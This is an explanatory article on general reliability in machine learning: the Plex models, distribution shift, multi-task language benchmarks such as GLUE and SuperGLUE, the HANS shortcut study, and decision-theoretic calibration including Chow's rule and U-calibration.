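# General reliability in machine learning: one model for many decision-making tasks without tuning for each

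## What general reliability means

Machine learning models are computer programs that learn from examples how to make predictions. A model has general reliability when it performs well across the many decisions that people base on its predictions, without its developers having to redesign or tune it for each one. Researchers at Google and the University of Oxford set out this goal in 2022 and presented two models they had built to pursue it, one for vision and one for language, jointly named Plex.

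Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a condition that can cause blindness, illustrates general reliability. A screening service might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to predict from a retinal scan whether the disease is present. The service also wants to use that prediction to decide which scans are doubtful enough for a doctor to review. If a patient's disease is more advanced than any in the scans the classifier learned from, the classifier should flag the scan as unfamiliar. A hospital in another country may then want to use the same classifier on its own patients, with its own cameras.

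Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran tests of this kind in *PLEX*. They trained models on scans from patients in the United States and evaluated them on scans from patients in India, where clinics used different equipment. In a separate test, the training scans showed mild retinopathy at worst, while the test scans showed moderate disease or worse, including signs such as bleeding inside the eye that were absent from the training data. Scans of severe cases are scarce, so a developer may well have only mild ones to train on. For referral, the model estimates its uncertainty about each diagnosis, and any scan whose uncertainty is above a threshold goes to a human expert. The threshold depends on how many scans the experts have time to review.

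### The definition and its three areas

Tran and colleagues' shortest definition of reliability is "the ability for a model to work consistently across real-world settings". A fuller version requires strong predictive performance and consistently good results over many decision-making tasks. In these tasks, the model's output is used to choose an action, such as accepting a diagnosis, deferring to a doctor, flagging an unfamiliar scan or picking the next scan for a specialist to label. General reliability also requires one model to handle all these tasks without customisation for any of them. Neither version sets a pass mark, so in practice reliability is a matter of degree, and researchers establish it by comparing models.

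The term comes from reliability engineering, which is concerned with risk assessment, testability and fault tolerance. Reliability engineers want to know how a component behaves under the conditions it will meet in service, including bad ones. Machine learning research has more often measured accuracy on test data drawn from the same source as the training data, which is weak evidence of how a model will perform at, for example, a hospital with different cameras. Tran and colleagues also list several related terms (robustness, safety, calibration, credibility, trustworthiness) and accept that these overlap in scope.

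The case for a general notion of reliability is that earlier research had studied its parts separately. Many studies had measured accuracy and confidence on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on artificially corrupted copies of it. Other researchers had developed methods solely for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and these often made performance worse in other respects. Nobody knew how far progress on one problem carried over to the rest. In language research, benchmarks such as GLUE had set a precedent by scoring one model on many tasks, which favours general-purpose techniques.

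The definition covers three areas. The first is uncertainty, which means that a model's output should show when the model is likely to be wrong. Part of this is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. For example, when a calibrated classifier gives diagnoses 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains or defers. Open set recognition means detecting inputs that belong to none of the training categories.

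The next area, robust generalisation, concerns the quality of the predictions themselves, both on new data from the original source and on data that differ from it. The last area, adaptation, concerns how the model learns. In few-shot learning, it has only a handful of labelled examples of each category. In active learning, it also helps choose which examples people label next, which matters when labels are expensive, such as when a specialist has to read every scan. Tran and colleagues also include lifelong learning in their definition, meaning that a model learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones, although none of the ten types of task in their evaluation tests this.

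A reliable model has to do well in all three areas. A classifier that usually diagnoses correctly but reports 99% confidence in its mistakes would be unsuitable for the screening service, because a doctor would never review those mistakes.

### Predictions and the data behind them

The predictive distribution, written p(y|x), has to serve all these purposes. It gives the probability the model assigns to each possible answer y for an input x. Suppose a classifier gives one scan a 97% probability of disease and another 55%. The diagnosis is the same for both, but the second scan is the obvious candidate for referral. The same probabilities can inform other decisions too, and none of these uses needs an extra component built for the purpose. The standard score for unfamiliarity in the Plex experiments is one minus the largest probability, which is 0.03 for the first scan and 0.45 for the second.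 For active learning, Tran and colleagues use the gap between the two largest probabilities, here 0.94 and 0.10, and send the examples with the smallest gaps for labelling.

Models such as Plex learn their predictive distributions in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large and varied dataset, which contained up to four billion images for the vision version of Plex. The second, fine-tuning, continues training on labelled data from one application, such as retina scans. Researchers then test the model on new data from that application and, separately, on data that differ from it in some known way.

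Such a difference is called a distribution shift. *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* (Tran and Lakshminarayanan, 2022), a plain-language account of the Plex work, lists four kinds. The full Plex paper illustrates them with pictures of dogs.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs of dogs might be shown a drawing of a dog, and the right answer is still "dog". The move from American to Indian retina scans is also covariate shift, even if the Indian clinics see more disease overall, as long as a given scan would receive the same diagnosis in either country.

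Semantic shift, or class shift, introduces categories that were absent from the training data. For example, a model trained only on dogs might be given an image of a coyote. None of its labels is correct, so the useful response is to flag the input, which is why open set recognition is the usual test for this kind of shift. The severe retinopathy cases are a medical example.

In subpopulation shift, a model is used on only one part of the population that its training data came from. For example, a model trained on all sorts of dogs might be used only on terriers. Its average performance over all dogs can be good even if it performs poorly on terriers, particularly if the training set contained few of them. A retina classifier would have the same problem in a clinic that treats only one age group.

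Label uncertainty is ambiguity in the correct answer. If people who look at a blurred photograph disagree about what it shows, the best prediction gives each answer a probability roughly equal to the share of people who chose it, and no improvement to the model will remove the disagreement. It is an awkward fit as a type of shift because training data can contain the same ambiguity. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and list the task under uncertainty. They restrict label uncertainty to evaluation on shifted data largely because collecting many human judgements for each image is expensive.

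### Three meanings of "without per-task tuning"

Per-task tuning is any change developers make for one task alone, whether to the model's architecture, training, settings or confidence score, or to a threshold. Researchers who claim to have avoided it can mean different things, depending on what they hold fixed and what they count as a task.

General reliability can mean that one training method works across many tasks. Developers choose an algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of each learning step), then use them to train a new model from scratch for each task. DreamerV3 is an example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. The DreamerV3 agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and practises on those predictions. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and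 colleagues (2025) applied DreamerV3 with one configuration to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, from simulated robots to Atari games and *Minecraft*.

Fixed settings usually fail across a wide range of tasks because rewards and sensor readings differ in size by orders of magnitude. DreamerV3 partly addresses this with the transformation symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(|x| + 1), which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large positive and negative ones.

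The claim of a single configuration applies only to the settings that govern learning. Hafner and colleagues chose the replay ratio, which determines how much the agent trains on each step of experience, to suit each benchmark's budget, and they found that higher ratios improve performance. They also varied the number of parallel simulated environments from one to 64, though this had seemed to make little difference in earlier experiments.

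A fixed configuration also does not guarantee consistent results. All ten *Minecraft* agents found diamonds, a long-standing challenge in the field. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which modifies the algorithm, describes its performance as not entirely consistent across tasks and its success at the diamond challenge as only occasional.

At the other extreme, one set of weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) serves every task without further training. TabPFN does this for tables of data, such as patient records with one column to predict. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, pretrained it once on around 100 million synthetic tables. Given a new table, it takes in the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Its output is again a full predictive distribution,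 which approximates p(y_test | X_test, X_train, y_train). The training examples appear to the right of the bar because they are part of the input, whereas an ordinary model would have used them to set its weights beforehand.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with at most 10,000 rows, 500 input columns and, for classification, ten classes. They scored methods on each dataset from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, while CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, averaged 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. Tuning raised TabPFN's score to 0.952, and a tuned ensemble of several TabPFN models reached 0.971. On regression, the prediction of numerical values, tuning raised TabPFN's score from 0.923 to 0.968.

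Prior Labs, which now develops TabPFN, recommends version 2.5 for datasets of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) suggests that the model's advantage may disappear in medicine. Users can also face a choice of weights. *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations* (2026), a study of gene-silencing molecules, compared six released sets of TabPFN weights, one of them intended for data with a particular shape. General reliability also requires handling distribution shift, as well as working without tuning. Hollmann and colleagues leave data that drift over time to future research, so their results do not settle how TabPFN would cope with distribution shift.

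Plex falls between DreamerV3 and TabPFN. Its developers fine-tune one pretrained model on each dataset and replace its final layer, so the weights for retina scans differ from the weights for photographs of birds. They do not alter the fine-tuned model further for each decision. Tran and colleagues describe "one general model" for vision and another for language, meaning that the models in each domain share a design and a starting point. The tuning they claim to avoid is for referral, flagging or shifted data.

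Even that narrower claim needs two qualifications. Few-shot and active learning require further training because they test learning itself. And in one experiment on unfamiliar images, Tran and colleagues used the pretrained model without fine-tuning. The model had no predictive distribution over the relevant categories, so they instead used a score based on distances within its internal representation of the images.

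A hospital that adopted Plex would therefore still need labelled retina scans and a round of training before the first diagnosis. But it could hope to avoid separate engineering projects for setting the referral rule, detecting unfamiliar diseases and handling scans from a different camera.

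## How multi-task language benchmarks inspired the goal

Reliability researchers took the idea of judging one model on many tasks from language processing. In 2018, most programs that analysed sentences did one job, such as deciding whether a film review was favourable, and performed poorly on text unlike their training data. That year, researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) to encourage broader models. GLUE is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models.

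### GLUE's nine tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks drawn from existing datasets. Several of the tasks concern entailment. One sentence entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true.

| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | Test examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
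| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
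| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence entails a copy of itself with a noun in place of a pronoun | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, and it suits tasks in which one answer is much more common than the other. Matthews correlation also accounts for categories of unequal size and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. The Pearson and Spearman coefficients measure how closely the model's similarity ratings follow human ones.

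To enter, researchers ran their model on the test inputs and uploaded its answers to a website for scoring. The correct answers for four of the tasks had never been public. If a task had two measures, the website averaged them. It then averaged the nine task scores with equal weight, so WNLI's 146 test examples counted as much as QQP's 391,000.

Wang and colleagues placed almost no restrictions on a model's design, so anyone could enter nine unrelated models, one for each task. They expected such entries to score worse than models that shared knowledge across tasks. A model trained only on RTE's 2,500 examples has had little chance to learn how English works, so it should do worse than one that has also learned from other tasks or text. They intended a good average score to require tasks to share much of a model, such as its trained weights, while still allowing some parts specific to each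 task.

Their first experiments moderately supported this expectation. They trained a network that used the same sentence-reading part for all nine tasks and a separate classifier for each, and compared it with nine separate networks of the same design. They tuned no settings for individual tasks. The best shared network averaged 70.0, compared with 66.5 for the best set of separate networks. Both used ELMo, which represents words using a pretrained language model, and attention, which lets a network compare each word of one sentence with each word of the other.

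The gain came mostly from tasks with little training data. Accuracy on RTE rose from 50.4% to 58.9%, and the Pearson correlation on STS-B, multiplied by 100, rose from 55.5 to 74.2. On MNLI, the task with the most training data, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.1%. Sharing did little without the better components, raising the plainest network's average only from 63.9 to 64.2. With CoVe, word representations taken from a translation model, sharing lowered the average from 64.0 to 62.9.

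GLUE also has a diagnostic set, which does not count towards the average. The researchers made it by editing sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers into pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, but not vice versa. Each pair counts twice, once in each direction, for a total of 1,100 examples. Labels show which points of grammar, logic or knowledge each example tests.

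The score for the diagnostic set is a version of Matthews correlation for three categories. Six language researchers who tried a sample of the examples averaged 0.80, while the best of the first models, trained on MNLI alone, scored 0.28. Its counterpart that shared a network across all nine tasks scored only 0.22 on these harder cases, despite having a higher GLUE average.

### Three approaches to generality

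Two months after GLUE, McCann, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce published *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018), a benchmark with the stricter aim of having a single set of weights perform ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and writing database queries. They turned every task into question answering. The model receives a text and a question such as "What is the translation from English to German?" and produces the answer word by word. The question specifies the task, so the model needs no parts reserved for any one task.

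The decathlon score adds up ten results, each out of 100. The best single model reached 571.7 on validation data, which researchers use to compare versions of a model during development. Ten separately trained copies of the same network would total 586.1. McCann and colleagues do not report that total, because ten models would also need a way of choosing which one to use.

The two totals are close, but sharing one model affected the tasks very differently. The translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7, while the score for extracting kinds of fact absent from the training data rose from 15.6 to 34.7. The shared model could also do some tasks it had not been trained on. Its training data included film reviews, and it correctly classified 82.1% of Amazon reviews as positive or negative without further training. When the researchers changed the two permitted answers to "happy" and "angry", accuracy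 fell only slightly.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took a less strict approach. They pretrained a Google language model, also called BERT, on 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces in each passage, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. The model also learned to predict whether one passage followed another. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of a fresh copy of the pretrained model on that task's data.

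What was general in BERT was therefore the pretrained model, because every task ended up with its own weights. Very little of each copy was new, however. To classify an input, the model condenses it into a list of numbers C, and a new final layer with weights W turns C into a probability for each possible answer:

p(y|x) = softmax(CWᵀ)

Softmax converts any set of scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a task with three answers, such as MNLI, W contains about 3,000 numbers, while the larger version of BERT has 340 million weights.

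Devlin and colleagues kept most training settings the same across the GLUE tasks but chose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) separately for each task from four candidates. Fine-tuning the larger model on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times with different random starting points and kept the best result. Under a strict definition this is per-task tuning, but it took little compute. Anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce each result in the paper within an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

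BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT, an earlier pretrained model that reads text only from left to right. On RTE, BERT's accuracy was 70.1% and GPT's was 56.0%. These results were close to what GLUE's designers had predicted about small datasets.

BERT still needed different kinds of output for different kinds of task, such as a category for one and a stretch of the input text for another. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which the language version of Plex later built on. T5 takes in text and produces text for every task. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that this format covers translation, summarisation and classification, where the output is the name of the category. It also covers tasks such as STS-B, because the model can learn to write the similarity rating as a string of digits.

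In pretraining, T5 learned to restore stretches of text that its developers had replaced with placeholders. Like BERT, it offered a pretrained starting point for many tasks. Its text-to-text format also made the technique more general, since one model design, one set of hyperparameters and one loss (the measure of error that training reduces) could serve any language task. Developers can still fine-tune a separate copy of T5 for each task instead of using a single set of weights for all of them.

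### How quickly models passed the human estimates

Scores on GLUE rose faster than its designers had planned for. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early July 2019, when GLUE was about 15 months old, the best score was 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special expertise. The top system beat the human estimate on four of the nine tasks. The strongest earlier entry without multi-task learning or pretraining beyond single words had scored 63.7.

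On the diagnostic set, however, the best result had risen to only 0.42, still far below the 0.80 that the language researchers scored, and the models did no better than chance on some points of grammar and logic. Models could thus score well on GLUE and still have large gaps in what they could infer from a sentence.

SuperGLUE, which replaced GLUE, kept its format and single average score but used eight harder tasks. Its designers chose the tasks from about 30 proposals and from the hardest parts of GLUE. Each task had to be solvable by most college-educated English speakers but difficult for BERT. Three of the tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples.

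People scored an estimated 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and a fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0. The best initial model scored 71.5 by giving BERT extra training before fine-tuning on some of the tasks. The extra training used MNLI for three tasks and a dataset about everyday situations for another, and the remaining four tasks had none. The largest gap between people and BERT was on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. People made no errors in the sample, while BERT did slightly worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. Later language models closed the overall gap as well.

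Like GLUE, SuperGLUE did not require models to share weights across tasks. Wang and colleagues contrast GLUE with the decathlon, which prohibited task-specific weights, and suggest that GLUE's looser rules had suited recent research. The models that did best on GLUE started from one pretrained model and fine-tuned it separately for each task, which the decathlon would not have allowed. A benchmark can therefore encourage general techniques without requiring a single model for every task.

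It is harder to say how much of the progress GLUE caused. Wang and colleagues attribute the rising scores to larger models, better architectures, and more computing power and data. Some of the progress would have happened without GLUE, but the benchmark gave the developers of GPT and BERT a shared way to demonstrate what their models could do, and it made the advantage of pretraining easy to see across nine tasks.

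GLUE's influence also depended on how people interpreted its score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress in language processing. Both benchmarks, however, were limited selections of existing English datasets.

### The analogy with reliability research

When Tran and colleagues presented Plex in 2022, they hoped that a shared suite of tasks would encourage general techniques for reliability, as GLUE had for language. Reliability research was split by method as well as by problem. Some researchers made models larger, some changed the architecture, and some combined the predictions of several models in ensembles. Others used Bayesian neural networks, which treat a model's weights as uncertain and average over many possible values. Each approach had improved reliability in some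 narrower sense, but little was known about how they interacted, and combining two useful methods sometimes made results worse.

Some of these problems had no standard measure either, so Tran and colleagues used two for selective prediction. Many earlier studies had also used much smaller models than the large pretrained ones that were becoming common, and a computationally heavy method that worked on a small network might be impractical on a large one.

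Earlier studies gave some reason to think that one pretrained model could be a useful starting point for several problems. Some had found that large pretrained models improved accuracy and calibration under covariate shift, and others had found that they improved open set recognition. But these separate findings did not establish that a single model could do well on everything at once.

Tran and colleagues assembled a suite of ten types of task and 40 datasets of images and text. They use 14 of the datasets for fine-tuning and 26 to test the resulting models on shifted data. Two of the datasets, ImageNet ReaL-H and NaLUE, are new. The first records how far people disagree about the content of each photograph, and the second tests uncertainty in conversational requests. Specialised models held the previous best results on most of the tasks they highlight. A method that improved the detection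 of unfamiliar inputs but damaged accuracy would score well on one part of the suite and poorly on another, so researchers have much less incentive to pursue a single score.

This account of a fragmented field comes from the Plex paper, and it also supports the paper's case for its own suite and models. But the specific complaint is easy to accept, because testing a method on only one problem doesn't show how it affects the others.

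The analogy is looser for the word "task", which means different things in GLUE and the Plex evaluation. GLUE's tasks are different questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Each has its own training data, and a separate copy of BERT can learn each one. In the Plex evaluation, several tasks are different uses of the same prediction, as with the retina scans. GLUE's history is therefore good evidence that shared pretraining helps with many kinds of question, but much less evidence that one set of probabilities can support many kinds of decision.

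### Where good GLUE scores were misleading

GLUE scores don't depend on a model's confidence. Two classifiers that give the same answers to every MNLI question receive the same score, even if one assigns 99% confidence to each of its mistakes and the other only 40%. A model could therefore lead the GLUE leaderboard with badly calibrated probabilities.

GLUE partly covers the other two areas of reliability. Its small training sets test whether a model can learn from limited data. MNLI includes a modest distribution shift, because half of the evaluation uses types of text absent from the training set. The smaller version of BERT scored 84.6% on familiar types of text and 83.4% on new ones, which looks like robust generalisation.

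A test called HANS showed that that result guaranteed little. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models did well on MNLI by using shortcuts based on the wording of the two sentences. For instance, a model might assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. It would then correctly decide that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it would wrongly give the same answer if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

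McCoy and colleagues tested three such shortcuts. For each, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all, using a vocabulary that kept the sentences plausible. They then fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS without further training.

| Shortcut: assume that a sentence entails... | Example on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
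|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. BERT averaged about 55% over the whole set, although it scored 84% on MNLI. It was wrong every time the two sentences differed only by a swap of subject and object. Three older types of model did even worse on the cases where the shortcuts fail, never scoring above 11%.

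The examples were also harder than MNLI for people, but people's errors followed a different pattern. Workers recruited online averaged 76%, and their accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the first sentence entailed the second. Three trained linguists averaged 97%. BERT's errors were almost all on examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Much of this is due to the training data. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 examples agree with the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation such as "not" only in the first sentence, and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation. The test examples were collected the same way, so a model that relies on shortcuts will usually pass. Testing on new types of text did not expose the problem because the subject matter changed but the shortcuts still worked.

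McCoy and colleagues also showed that BERT could do better with different training data. They added 30,000 examples built on the HANS templates, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the model. Its accuracy rounded to 100% on every part of HANS, and its score on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The improvement partly carried over to another dataset. On short sentences where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, but on longer ones it rose only from 26% to 33%.

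This repair required researchers to first work out which shortcuts the model was using. General reliability requires more, because a hospital or company will rarely know in advance how its own data will make a model fail. HANS also tests only correctness. McCoy and colleagues took the model's most probable answer and ignored its probability, so their results don't show whether BERT gave lower probabilities to its mistakes on HANS than to its correct answers on MNLI. If it did, a user could have referred the low-probability answers to a person, even though the model had learned the wrong rule. Tran and colleagues later included MNLI and HANS in an evaluation that measures the quality of the probabilities as well as the answers.

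## Why one probability forecast can serve many decisions

A person who has accurate probabilities and knows how serious each mistake would be can work out the best action without knowing anything else about the model. If some mistakes become more or less serious, the person can repeat the calculation with the same probabilities. General reliability is based on this idea from decision theory. Much recent theory is about which weaker properties are enough, because no real model gets its probabilities exactly right.

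### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of taking action a when the true answer is y. The function ℓ is a loss function, and for a small problem it is just a table of costs. The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, weighted by the probability of each answer. The best action is the one that makes this average smallest:

a*(x) = argmin_a Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(y, a)

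The model supplies the forecast p(y|x) and the user supplies the loss function ℓ, so a new task requires a new ℓ but no change to the model. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that provides one skin disease model to many hospitals. The hospitals have different loss functions because they offer different treatments, and a single hospital's loss function can change when a new treatment becomes available.

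Deferring to a person is a simple case. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and deferral costs c. If the model answers, it should give its most probable class, and its expected cost is then the probability that this class is wrong, 1 − max p(y|x). Deferral is cheaper when

c < 1 − max p(y|x), or equivalently max p(y|x) < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) attributes to a 1970 paper by Chow. For an input with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), answering has an expected loss of 0.3. If deferring has a loss of 0.2, the model should defer, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.8. If deferring has a loss of 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.6 and the model should answer. The loss from deferring can also differ between inputs, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*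 (2023). A hospital might use this version if some scans need a scarcer specialist than others.

Chow's rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong. Suppose a website uses a model to estimate the probability p that a comment is harmful, and can leave the comment up, remove it or send it to a moderator who always judges correctly. The site sets these costs:

| True state of the comment | Leave up | Remove | Send to moderator |
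|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 10p | 2(1 − p) | 1 |

The site should leave a comment up when p is below 0.1, remove it when p is above 0.5 and send it to a moderator in between. For a comment with a 15% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is 1.5 for leaving it up, 1.7 for removing it and 1 for sending it to a moderator. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the site would leave this comment up, because the model is 85% confident that it is acceptable.

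A children's website might assign a loss of 50 to leaving a harmful comment up. It would then leave comments up only when p is below 0.02. A comment with p = 0.05 would stay up on the general site but go to a moderator on the children's site, although both sites use the same model and forecast.

### When the probabilities are wrong

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 inputs but is right on only 700. If each error costs 1 and each deferral costs c = 0.2, answering all the inputs appears to cost 100, while deferring them all costs 200. The user therefore lets the model answer, and the true cost is 300.

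The same overconfidence does no harm when c = 0.4, because answering is better at both 0.9 and 0.7, or when c = 0.05, because deferring is better at both. Only a user whose c lies between 0.1 and 0.3 makes the wrong choice.

A developer who knows the costs in advance can train a model to learn only where the thresholds for that task fall. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains that with two classes and c = 0.2, it is enough to know that a class has a probability above 0.8. Whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. A model for many tasks has to distinguish those two figures, because another user's threshold may be 0.9.

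Calibration is a weaker requirement than exact probabilities. A model that forecasts a yes-or-no event is calibrated if

Pr(y = 1 | p(x) = v) = v

for every value v that it outputs. Individual cases with a forecast of 30% may have very different true probabilities, as long as these average 30%.

With more than two classes, calibration has several versions. Confidence calibration concerns only the top class and its stated probability. Distribution calibration covers the whole forecast, so among inputs with the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third. If the actual shares were 70%, 0% and 30%, the model could still have confidence calibration, and decisions made with Chow's rule would be unaffected. But if the third class were a dangerous cancer, a hospital that relied on the stated 10% might treat too few patients.

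Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.05. Using this model, the hospital would refer everybody, for a total loss of 50 per 1,000 patients. Another calibrated model might give half the patients a probability of 0.02 and the other half 0.18. The hospital would then refer only the higher-risk half, and the total loss would fall to 35, with 25 from referrals and 10 from missed cases.

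### Scoring rules and the decisions behind them

A proper scoring rule can tell these two models apart. It is a loss function for forecasts with the property that a forecaster who believes an event has probability q minimises the expected loss by stating q. Two common examples for an event y, where y = 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, are:

- Brier score: (y − p)²
- Log loss: −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

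With several classes, log loss is −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the classes. To see why the Brier score is proper, take its expected value when the true probability is q:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. The absolute error |y − p|, by contrast, is not proper. If q = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = 1.

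For the model that predicts 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, the average Brier score is 0.25 and the average log loss is 0.76. Predicting 0.7 would lower them to 0.21 and 0.61. The more informative of the two disease models also has a better Brier score, at 0.084 compared with 0.090 for the constant forecast. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, since it has no upper limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero.

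A good average score does not guarantee good decisions for everyone. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an event happens half the time. A forecaster always states a probability of 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.2, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5.

Suppose a user has to bet for or against each event. A bet for the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. The user should therefore bet for the event whenever its probability is above 0.1. Someone who always assumes 0.5 bets for it every time and gains 0.4 per round on average. Someone who trusts the forecaster gains only 0.3, despite the forecaster's better Brier score, because they bet against the event when the forecaster states 0, and it still happens 20% of those times. If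 the forecaster had stated 0.2 and 0.8 instead, this user would have gained 0.4.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper scoring rule, some forecasts score at least about as well as always forecasting the base rate but cause serious losses for some user.

Each user has their own scoring rule. Suppose a user receives a forecast p, takes the action that is best if p is correct, and then learns the outcome. The user's loss depends only on p and the outcome, and it is a proper loss because an incorrect forecast can only lead to an equal or worse action on average. Serving every possible user therefore means doing well on every proper loss at once.

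### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues define U-calibration to formalize this goal. A forecaster makes T predictions and sees each outcome before making the next prediction. For each loss, the forecaster's regret is their total loss minus the total loss from predicting the base rate every time, where the base rate is calculated afterwards from all T outcomes. The U-calibration error is the largest regret over all proper losses with values between −1 and 1. If it grows more slowly than T, the average disadvantage of trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate shrinks to zero for every user.

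Ordinary calibration is enough for one forecast to serve many decisions. Calibration error is the sum, over every probability the forecaster has stated, of the gap between the number of events that probability implied and the number that happened. No user's regret can exceed four times this sum. But calibration is slow to achieve. When outcomes can follow any pattern, every method's worst-case calibration error over T forecasts grows at least as fast as T^0.528, whereas the best possible regret for a single loss grows as √T.

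Kleinberg and colleagues found a randomised method whose expected U-calibration error grows only as √T over T forecasts. This matches the growth rate users could achieve by running their own learning algorithms with full knowledge of their loss functions.

Calibration error can change greatly when forecasts change in ways that hardly affect decisions. Suppose half the events happen and a forecaster always states 0.5, which is perfect calibration. Shifting each forecast by a different tiny amount towards the actual outcome makes the forecasts slightly better for everyone. But each stated probability now occurs only once, so it is compared with a single outcome, either 0 or 1, and the measured calibration error becomes very large.

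The proof also gives a practical way to check U-calibration. Up to terms that don't affect regret, any bounded proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of V-shaped losses. Each V-shaped loss corresponds to a choice between two actions, where the decision-maker switches from one to the other at some probability v. Checking the regret for every threshold v gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two.

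The guarantee assumes almost nothing about the events, but it compares the forecasts only with the base rate, so a weather forecaster could satisfy it without looking at satellite images. With K possible outcomes, the regret of the original method grows as K√T. The guarantee is also slightly weaker in this case, because it limits the expected regret for each loss separately, and the loss that turns out worst in a particular run may exceed that limit.

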